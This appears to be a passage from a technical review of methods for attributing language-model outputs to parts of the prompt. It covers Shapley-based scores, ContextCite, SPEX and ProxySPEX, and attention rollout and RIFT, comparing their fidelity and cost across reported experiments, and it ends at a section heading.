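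Naudot and colleagues measured speed and agreement by asking gpt-4.1-mini to name the most likely disease from lists of 4 to 10 symptoms. They scored each reply by its similarity in meaning to the reply for the full list, and used Shapley values computed from fresh answers as the standard. Shapley values computed from cached answers agreed with the standard most consistently as the number of symptoms changed. Agreement fluctuated notably for leave-one-out scores, and a window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both Shapley calculations, and about linearly for the leave-one-out and window methods.

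These results fit the theory but provide little evidence about fidelity. The standard was itself a noisy estimate, the timings come from two runs for each number of symptoms, and ten short symptoms are very different from an ordinary prompt.

### TokenSHAP and SyntaxShap

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, score the words of a prompt using text output alone. They run every leave-one-out mask and a random sample of others, and compare each reply with the original by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. A word's score is the average similarity of the replies with the word in the prompt minus the average without it. (A method with a similar name, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, computes exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour stand-in and not for the language model itself.)

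TokenSHAP's plain averages are not Shapley values, because the Shapley formula weights masks by how many units they keep. If three words have an effect only when all three are present, each word's Shapley value is one third of that effect, but the difference between the plain averages over masks with and without the word is one quarter. TokenSHAP then rescales the scores, but this doesn't correct their proportions when other words in the prompt have effects that don't depend on the rest.

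To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether those words scored lower than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for scores Llama 3 gave when asked, and 0.017 for random numbers. Random numbers should show no gap, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may be chance. The test did not include LIME or plain leave-one-out. The lack of a leave-one-out comparison looks more serious given a second experiment, in which random masks improved on the leave-one-out masks only once the sample covered about 40% of all possible masks. For 20 words, that would take more than 400,000 model calls.

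*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses grammar to reduce the number of masks. A parser arranges the sentence as a tree, with the main word at the top and the words that depend on it below. Every permitted set contains some words from one level and all the words from the levels above it. If the parser puts "film" at the top, "bad" below it and "not" below "bad", the scores for the example are 0 for "film", −0.40 for "bad" and 0.17 for "not". They add up to −0.23 instead of 0.30 because SyntaxShap does not satisfy efficiency, but they show that "bad" is a negative word for this model.

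Amara and colleagues compared methods on next-word prediction with GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They kept the top-ranked half of each sentence and added up the fall in probability over the model's ten likeliest next words. Lower numbers are better, and these are averages over three data sets:

| Method | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.250 | 0.686 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.273 | 0.731 |
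| SyntaxShap | 0.327 | 0.583 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted by tree level | 0.367 | 0.587 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.520 | 0.658 |
| LIME | 0.579 | 0.642 |
| Random scores | 0.550 | 0.647 |

Sampled Shapley values came close to the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on Mistral, the larger and more capable model. Partition SHAP was near the random level on both. SyntaxShap did best on Mistral, though this may be partly due to its design. If it tends to rank the verb and subject highly, the half-sentence that remains will read more like normal text, whether or not the model relied on those words. The weighted version also multiplies each score by a factor that depends only on the word's place in the tree, so its scores partly reflect English grammar.

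### Why complete and linear scores can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from scores are unsafe in general: that increasing a feature with a positive score would increase the output, and that changing a feature with a zero score would do nothing.

Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method produces scores that add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output over some baseline inputs, which is the same property as efficiency. A method is linear, in the narrow sense used here, if it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would get alone whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

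The theorem also assumes that the features vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the family of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

Now suppose that a user must decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

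$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss that ignores the scores already achieves a total of 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature has any local effect.

A model with a single feature shows how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, so completeness alone fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. One model's output rises steadily from 0.50 at the baseline to 0.80 at the input, where it is still rising. Another model's output rises from 0.50 to 0.90 halfway, then drops to 0.80 at the input, where it is still falling. The feature gets a score of 0.30 in both models. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the method has to score a sum of such models one feature at a time.

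This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained models, using ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of whether a feature should go up or down, or whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was about as poor as guessing.

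Despite the theorem, Shapley values still divide the output correctly according to their own definition, and for a linear model they show how each feature acts. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Most importantly, a user can test the model directly by running it repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the limit on how fast the output can change is known.

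Strictly, the theorem does not cover SHAP on text. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word in a SHAP explanation has only two, present and absent. The warning still applies in practice, because "bad" and "film" both score zero in the example and only one of them is irrelevant. Either word can be checked directly by running the model once with the word and once without it.

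### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*, which concerns many trained models rather than a single one. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

The theorem is about global importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a data set. It considers a group of correlated features and a collection of models, such as those trained on the same data with different random seeds. It assumes only that, for any two features in the group, the first is more important in some model and the second is more important in another. No single ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across all of them and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up.

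The proof is that a complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for every model. The order is reversed in at least one model in the collection, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over about 25 models and reporting a tie where the features remain indistinguishable.

Caraker and colleagues found that 52 of 77 public data sets had at least one pair of correlated features whose order of SHAP importance differed from the majority order in more than 10% of 20 retrained models. Correlated features didn't always have an unstable order. In Lending Club loan data, three correlated pairs kept a stable order because one feature in each was clearly more important. Estimation error alone doesn't explain the instability. On breast-cancer data, 380 of 435 feature pairs were unstable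 across 20 retrained neural networks, compared with 47 when KernelSHAP ran 20 times on one fixed network.

None of this implies that SHAP is unstable for one fixed language model and one prompt, which the theorem does not cover. The result matters more when a provider replaces a model with a retrained version, because an importance ranking from the old model may not hold for the new one. Caraker and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this in text, though they ranked words by attention weights rather than SHAP values. They fine-tuned DistilBERT five times on film reviews. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, and two of the five models disagreed with the other three on the order of "not" and "bad".

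## Attribution for long prompts

Most of the experiments described so far use a single sentence or a short review as input. A prompt that contains retrieved documents can have hundreds of sentences, so attribution takes more compute because there are more units to score and the model processes more text in each call. Methods for long prompts reduce this computation by scoring large units before small ones, by assuming that only a few units matter, or by running something that needs less compute than the model itself. SPEX and ProxySPEX also score combinations of units, which additive scores cannot represent because they assign one number to each unit.

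### MExGen: from passages down to words

MExGen, the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues introduced, starts with coarse units and refines them:

1. Divide the document into paragraphs or sentences and score each one.
2. Split the highest-scoring units into phrases or words and leave the rest whole.
3. Score this mixed set of units, and split again if more detail is needed.

For a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 801 model calls. Scoring the sentences first, and then only the words in the three highest-scoring sentences, takes 101 calls (1 + 40 + 60).

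MExGen can score units with leave-one-out, or with versions of LIME and SHAP whose number of calls grows in proportion to the number of units. The LIME version, C-LIME, makes five or ten calls per unit instead of a fixed total of 5,000. It also removes only a few units at a time, so its samples stay much closer to the real prompt than LIME's, which lack about half the text on average.

For models that return only text, users can compare a new answer with the original in any of five ways: the similarity of the two answers' vectors, BERTScore, two measures of the probability a separate model assigns to the original answer given the new one, and the probability that the original answer implies the new one. Comparing new answers is slower than scoring a stored one because the model has to generate each new answer token by token.

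Monteiro Paes and colleagues found MExGen more faithful than the available alternatives in tests on summarisation and question answering. One alternative was to ask language models, including one as capable as DeepSeek-V3, to rank the important passages. The result comes mainly from a deletion test, which has the bias already described.

MExGen assumes that a passage containing an important sentence will score highly as a whole. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) checked this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A paragraph's leave-one-out score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

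The assumption fails when a document repeats a fact. If two passages both give Beyoncé's birthplace, both score close to zero, as the adjectives in "superb, wonderful film" do, so MExGen may not split either passage. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) argues that such repetition also breaks evaluations that accept only one passage as the correct source.

### ContextCite: assuming that few sentences matter

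Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score all the sentences of a context together from a small number of random removals. Each removal keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability. The model then computes the probability $p$ of its original response given the shortened context, and ContextCite converts this to $y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear surrogate better than a probability does. With $m$ removals, the scores $A_i$ are the ones that minimise

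$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(y_j - A_0 - \sum_i A_i z_{ji}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |A_i| ,$$

where $z_{ji}$ is 1 if removal $j$ kept sentence $i$. This is Lasso, the regression that LIME uses to choose its words. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite scored 98 sentences from only 32 removals. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 scores from 32 results, but the penalty $\lambda$ pushes most scores to exactly zero, so 32 results can be enough if few sentences matter.

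Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether only a few sentences matter by counting those whose removal changed the probability of a response by a factor of at least two. For summaries and answers by Llama-3-8B, this number was usually small even when the context was long.

The ContextCite paper measures fidelity by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of new random removals, and by the fall in log probability when the top-ranked sentences are removed. In tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets (HotpotQA, TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail), ContextCite was effective at finding the sentences behind a response. However, the rank correlation can be high even if the predicted effects are the wrong size.

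*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter figure for additive scores in general. On HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences, the best additive scores reached an $R^2$ of 0.53 with about 30,000 masks. Random error is negligible with that many masks, so the roughly half of the variance left unexplained must come mainly from joint effects between sentences, which additive scores would not capture even with more masks.

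ContextCite handles repeated facts better than leave-one-out does. If an answer needs at least one of two identical sentences, each sentence matters in the half of the removals where the other is missing, so each gets about half the credit. With five copies, each gets only a sixteenth, which Lasso may shrink to zero.

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed response, so in practice it explains open-weight models. It also takes a lot of compute in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces statements back through the turns of an agent's conversation, ran the model over the whole conversation 64 times for each ContextCite explanation, compared with once for scores computed from attention.

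### Cheaper stand-ins for the model

AttriBoT computes leave-one-out scores and reduces the cost of each step. It combines three shortcuts:

- **Caching:** In a decoder, removing a sentence does not affect the computation for the text before it. Reusing that part saves about half the work and leaves the scores unchanged, apart from rounding.
- **Hierarchy:** AttriBoT scores paragraphs first, keeps only the best ones and scores their sentences within the shortened context. With ten paragraphs of eight sentences, keeping two paragraphs makes the calculation about 6.6 times faster.
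- **A smaller model:** A model from the same family scores the large model's response. Replacing a model of 70 billion parameters with one of 8 billion makes each run almost nine times cheaper.

Together these can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so that it takes one-thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as the large models. They judged accuracy by whether the fast scores ranked the same sources at the top as the exact leave-one-out scores, and AttriBoT was more accurate than earlier attribution methods.

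The loss in accuracy depends on the shortcut. When a small model selected which half of the sources to keep, it retained 90% of the important ones. The large model can rescore the remaining sources, but it cannot recover the important ones that were dropped. The small model's scores are evidence about the large model only because Liu and colleagues compared the two directly. Anyone using a different pair of models would need to repeat that comparison on a sample of prompts.

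*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses gradients from small open-weight models to rank the earlier items in an agent's history, without querying the model whose action it explains. Each ranking takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A system that combined several such rankings identified the right source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model given the same task.

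*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the model's own leave-one-out scores with a number of calls that does not depend on prompt length. It treats removing a token as gradually weakening the attention to it, and writes the output as a Taylor series around the full prompt. A single gradient gives the linear term for every token, and derivatives in random directions estimate the higher terms. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of calls grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the calls.

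The guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability. Their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with this condition. The method needs white-box access, and each call takes more compute than an ordinary run because it includes higher-order derivatives.

TokenShapley, from Xiao and colleagues, builds its nearest-neighbour stand-in by storing each context token with a vector for the text that precedes it. To explain one token of the response, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar to the question and the response so far, then takes a vote among them to predict the next token. A set of context tokens is worth 1 if its vote yields the token in the response and 0 otherwise. For this simple classifier, the number of steps needed to compute exact Shapley values grows with the square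 of the number of tokens instead of exponentially.

TokenShapley was 11–23% more accurate than earlier methods on two data sets that test whether an attribution finds the evidence for particular words. But it finds text that supports a response, which may not be the text that caused the response. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the response token. In one of Monteiro Paes and colleagues' examples, a model's summary turns "M54", the name of a British road, into "motorway", and TokenShapley could not give "M54" a positive score for that word.

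### SPEX: scoring combinations of units

An additive explanation of the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" gives positive scores to both "never" and "fails", as Kang and colleagues point out, although the praise comes from the two words together. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids this by writing the value function as a Fourier series over sets of units,

$$v = \sum_{T \subseteq N} F(T)\prod_{i \in T} s_i ,$$

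where $s_i$ is +1 if unit $i$ is present and −1 if it is missing. For "not bad film", this gives

$$v = 0.45 + 0.15\,s_{\text{not}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{not}}\,s_{\text{bad}} .$$

The other five of the eight coefficients are zero. Each term's squared coefficient is the amount of variation it explains over random masks, which is 0.0225 for "not" and 0.04 for the pair. The additive part therefore explains 36% of the total, so no weighted sum could exceed an $R^2$ of 0.36 in the earlier example.

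A text with 100 units has $2^{100}$ coefficients, so SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. It looks for the large ones as follows:

1. Tie the units at random to eight switches, so that the switches produce 256 masks. Run the model on all of them and take the Fourier transform of the results. Each of the 256 numbers that come out is a sum of many coefficients, but usually contains at most one large one.
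2. Repeat the 256 masks with certain units flipped, so that present units become missing and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of flipped units, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. SPEX chooses the flips according to an error-correcting code from digital communications, which allows it to read the pattern even if small coefficients disturb some of the signs.
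3. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which may uncover others, and continue until no more appear.

SPEX does this with three random sets of switches. For 93 to 215 units, it uses the unflipped masks plus 40 flips, which takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 20,000 calls for 100 units. Either number is a tiny fraction of all possible masks but far too many calls for most users of a large model.

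Kang and colleagues compared $R^2$ on 10,000 new random masks per text. They used DistilBERT for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for HotpotQA and DROP. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The table includes Banzhaf values, which average the change from adding a unit to each possible set of other units, weighting every set equally.

| Data set and units | Number of units | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
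|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, words | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, words | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, words | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |

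Kang and colleagues describe the improvement over additive scores as about 20%, but it ranges from 0.04 to 0.49 in these rows. The tests replaced every removed unit with an "unknown" token, so the typical input had placeholders for half its content. Such inputs are highly abnormal for instruction-tuned models, at least judging by the earlier results for Gemma-2b. SPEX may therefore be partly predicting how Llama responds to damaged text.

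Interactions can still suggest things to check. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. SHAP attributed the errors to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the well-known original puzzle.

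### What SHAP's negative R² means

SHAP's $R^2$ of −17.31 has largely the same cause as the −0.28 for "not bad film". A Shapley surrogate has to match the model on the full and the empty text, so its average prediction over random masks that keep each unit with probability one half is always halfway between those two outputs. The model's actual average can be far from that midpoint.

Suppose a long review has a value of 0 when empty and 1 when complete, and random halves of it have values averaging about 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Shapley surrogate predicts 0.5 on average, so its mean squared error is at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$. That is 16 times the variance of 0.01, so its $R^2$ is at most −15. Adding 0.4 to the surrogate's constant would correct the average prediction without changing any word's score. The problem is worse for long texts because their random halves tend to resemble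 one another, which makes the variance in the denominator of $R^2$ small.

Kang and colleagues derive formulas in which a unit's Shapley value differs from its Banzhaf value only through interactions among an odd number of units, three or more. If those interactions are weak, the two methods give nearly the same scores and ranking, yet one could have an $R^2$ of 0.59 and the other −17.31. Banzhaf values also have an advantage in this test because they are by construction the additive scores that best fit uniformly random masks.

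Sampling error may contribute to SHAP's poor results on the longest texts, but it cannot explain the −1.09 on HotpotQA contexts of 8 to 15 sentences, where the number of model calls was close to or above the number of possible masks. A single text can also strongly affect the averages, because $R^2$ has no lower limit and each group of film reviews contained only 20 texts. One review with an $R^2$ of −300 would lower its group's average by 15.

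The negative values confirm that SHAP scores poorly predict what a model will do with half a prompt. Showing that SHAP also ranks the wrong words first would require a separate test of the ranking, such as a deletion curve.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

ProxySPEX needs fewer model calls than SPEX because it assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of units has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. In two tests, about 200 coefficients were enough.

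Decision trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split on one unit at a time. In "not bad film", a tree would split on "not" first, since "not" raises the probability by 0.30 on average. Within each branch, "bad" has a clear effect, +0.40 with "not" and −0.40 without it. If neither word had an average effect, splitting on either one first would not improve the fit, and the tree could miss their interaction.

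To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues took the $k$ largest coefficients, each of which belongs to a group of units. They removed one unit at a time from each group and measured what share of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the $k$ largest. The three nonzero coefficients of "not bad film" score 83%, because the coefficient for "not" is among them but the one for "bad" is not. On 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, the average was above 80% for every $k$ they tried.

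That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because single words score 100% almost automatically. Removing the word from a single-word group leaves only the empty set, whose coefficient is nearly always among the largest. The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with text, and neither is a generative language model. The trees also did poorly in simulations without a hierarchy.

ProxySPEX's tenfold reduction in model calls relative to SPEX was also measured on DistilBERT and CLIP. In a broader comparison, which included Llama models on HotpotQA and DROP, ProxySPEX was on average 15–25% more faithful than Lasso, the kind of additive surrogate that ContextCite uses. ProxySPEX used up to $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ units, or about 5,300 for 100 units. It kept improving as the number of masks grew, even after Lasso had stopped.

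In May 2026, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues introduced a successor, ProxySHAP, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. They object that ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. ProxySHAP also fits trees, but it can then use the trees' errors on the same masks to correct the scores. It also extracts interactions from deep trees much faster. Across 54 data sets, it came closer to the exact interaction scores than ProxySPEX did, with both small and large numbers of calls.

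The correction works well for single units but can make the scores of larger groups worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units. For longer inputs, the number of calls should be much larger than $n^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the size of the largest group to be scored. Correcting the scores of triples in a prompt of 200 sentences would take far more than 40,000 calls. A user with a long prompt would therefore normally rely on the trees alone.

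## Attention rollout: reading influence from attention weights

A language model computes attention weights in every layer as it produces an answer. If those weights showed what the answer depended on, explaining the answer would need no further runs of the model, whereas ContextCite needs dozens and SPEX tens of thousands. Attention rollout is a common way to turn the weights into one score per token.

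### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain predictions before rollout existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer near the output. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores averaged about 0.30. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but Jain and Wallace could shift the attention to other words, chiefly "was", without changing the prediction.

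In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce such weights, the results differed less from the original weights than Jain and Wallace's had.

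They then passed several sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. When recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, this network reached an F1 score of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the adversarial ones and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations with other importance measures convincing, and those correlations matter most to someone who wants to know what an answer depended on.

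Unlike these networks, current language models stack dozens of attention layers, and by the upper layers the vector at each position mixes information from many tokens. A large weight on the position of "bad" is therefore not necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

### How rollout works

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to trace the mixing back to the input tokens:

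1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads, the parallel sets of weights that the layer computes. This gives a matrix $A$ whose row $i$ shows how position $i$ divides its attention.
2. Add the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection that carries each position's own vector forward.
3. Halve the result, so that every row adds up to one again.
4. Multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers together.
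5. Read off the row of the position that produces the answer. In a decoder, this is the last token of the prompt.

In symbols, the scores are the answer position's row of

$$P = R^{(L)} R^{(L-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A^{(\ell)} + I\bigr).$$

Abnar and Zuidema also introduced attention flow, which uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow from it to the answer position.

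"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer encoder that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. It measured each token's effect on the output by replacing the token with an "unknown" token. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects and flow 0.70, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights. Rollout had almost no advantage on DistilBERT, where its correlation with gradients was 0.13 and that of raw attention was 0.09.

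Rollout leaves out much of what the model computes. It ignores the value vectors, which hold the information that attention passes along, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector still gets a high score. It also skips the feed-forward layers, which transform each position's vector between attention steps. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that these layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

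Rollout scores also do not depend on which answer the user wants explained. For "not bad film", rollout gives the same three numbers for the label "positive" as for "negative". It cannot show that a word counted against an answer, because all its scores are zero or more.

### A three-token example

Suppose that a two-layer decoder processes "not bad film" as three tokens, and that each token attends equally to itself and all earlier ones. A causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so "not" attends only to itself. Both layers then have the matrices

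$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & 0 \\ \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row of $R \times R$ is about 0.32 for "not", 0.24 for "bad" and 0.44 for "film". Any other three tokens would get the same scores, since the attention here doesn't depend on the words. "Film" scores highest because the residual connection keeps much of the last position's own information in place. In a real prompt, the last position often holds a formatting marker, which would get the high score instead.

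"Not" outscores "bad" only because it comes earlier. Its information can reach the last position by three routes: directly in the first layer ($\tfrac16 \times \tfrac23$), directly in the second ($1 \times \tfrac16$), or through the position of "bad" ($\tfrac14 \times \tfrac16$). "Bad" has only the two direct routes, $\tfrac16 \times \tfrac23$ and $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac16$. The extra route accounts for half the lead. The other half arises because "not" has no earlier token to attend to, so its position keeps all of its own information.

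Adding layers makes this much worse. With 12 such layers "not" would score 0.94, and with 28 it would score more than 0.999.

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders without a causal mask, but they warned that in decoders both rollout and flow would favour early tokens unless the user first corrected for how many positions each token can attend to. One simple correction would be to divide each score by the score that equal attention produces, which would give all three tokens here the same score.

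### Counting routes

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, generalise the argument about routes. In each layer, information can stay where it is or move to a later position. For a token $d$ positions before the answer position in a model with $L$ layers, the number of possible routes is

$$\binom{d + L - 1}{L - 1}.$$

In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer position has only 28 routes to it, while a token 100 positions away has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the results. If every step had the same weight, a token's score would be proportional to its number of routes. Real attention weights are far from equal, but a vast number of weak routes can still add up to a higher score than a few strong ones.

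RIFT scores a token by its single best route instead. Jin and colleagues treat the network as an electrical circuit in which a step with weight $c$ (an entry of $R$) has resistance $1/c$. The score is

$$\text{RIFT} = \left( \min_{\text{routes}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell} \right)^{-1}.$$

A weak step of 0.01 adds 100 to a route's resistance, so a high score requires a route without weak steps. In the three-token example, the best route from "not" has a resistance of 1 + 6 = 7 and the best from "bad" has 1.33 + 6 = 7.33. "Not" leads by only 5% under RIFT, compared with 35% under rollout. With 28 layers, its score would be 27% higher than that of "bad" under RIFT and more than 1,600 times higher under rollout.

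### Testing rollout against word replacements

Jin and colleagues compared these scores with measured effects in four decoders: the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. After an exploratory phase, they froze their code and decision rule, then ran 576 new prompts. Of these, 448 were artificial lookup tasks. Some listed records such as "river: M" and asked for the letter that belonged to a key. Others required two lookups in a row, or gave a key two conflicting values and asked for the first. The remaining 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD data set, each with a one-word answer copied from the text.

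In each prompt they scored 12 tokens. They replaced each one with another of the same kind, such as a different letter, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They did this twice with different replacements and averaged the sizes of the two changes to measure the token's influence. The table gives average rank correlations with this influence, except in the column on the two replacements, which shows how well their effects agreed.

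| Task | Prompts | Two replacements | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two lookups | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Jin and colleagues divided the prompts into nine sets by model and type of text. RIFT's correlation with measured influence was between 0.52 and 0.68 in every set, and RIFT beat rollout, flow and closeness in all 27 comparisons. On SQuAD, RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 tokens in 115 of 128 prompts.

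Rollout scores mostly followed token position, with earlier tokens scoring higher. Their correlation with closeness to the answer position ranged from −0.91 to −0.54. Attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. The measured effects had almost no relation to position, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.12.

This is strong evidence against using standard rollout on decoders, but weaker evidence that RIFT will work in general. Every answer was a single token, and in most tasks the model only had to find and copy it. Earlier research had found attention heads that specialise in copying, so a single strong route is expected in those tasks. In at least 94% of prompts, the best route from the token that held the answer did go to the answer position in one step. The experiment did not cover judgements such as the sentiment of "not bad film", where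 two words act together.

Much of RIFT's success also came from separating the relevant records from the filler. On the lookup tasks, a score that only marked the relevant records reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, while RIFT's correlation among the other tokens was only 0.19 to 0.33. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and the models at most 4 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues also did not test the fix that Abnar and Zuidema suggested, which is to correct rollout and flow for position.

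Adding up paths can also help. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how models reason about images, where evidence can pass through many words of reasoning before it reaches the answer. Its method, VTRACE, adds up paths between tokens, not between layers, and takes value vectors into account. In one example, where the crucial evidence was an officer's cap, direct scores ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, the best single path ranked it 51st, and the sum over all paths ranked it 2nd. On six visual benchmarks, VTRACE was more faithful than seven other methods, including rollout.

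### How much of the position effect is real

Language models often make less use of information in the middle of a long prompt than at either end, so a faithful method should show some effect of position. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout's average score at each position with the average measured influence of tokens there.

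They blame part of rollout's error on the fixed weight of one half. Their version uses

$$R^{(\ell)} = (1 - \lambda_\ell)\, I + \lambda_\ell A^{(\ell)},$$

and estimates $\lambda_\ell$ for each layer from the relative strength of the attention update and the residual stream. A smaller $\lambda$ leaves more information in place and so favours recent tokens. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in both layers, the scores for "not bad film" would be 0.07, 0.06 and 0.87.

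Across 30 combinations of model and data set, the average distance between the calculated and measured profiles was 0.62 when rollout ignored the residual connection and 0.09 with the new version. The new version also reduced the distance by about 85% compared with rollout that gave the residual connection a fixed weight of one half. Some of the improvement may come from the value vectors, which Herasimchyk and colleagues also included for models with rotary position encoding, the type used in Llama and Qwen3.

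These profiles are averages over many texts, so a method could match them perfectly and still fail to identify the important words in a particular prompt. Jin and colleagues tested for this failure.

### Adding value vectors and gradients

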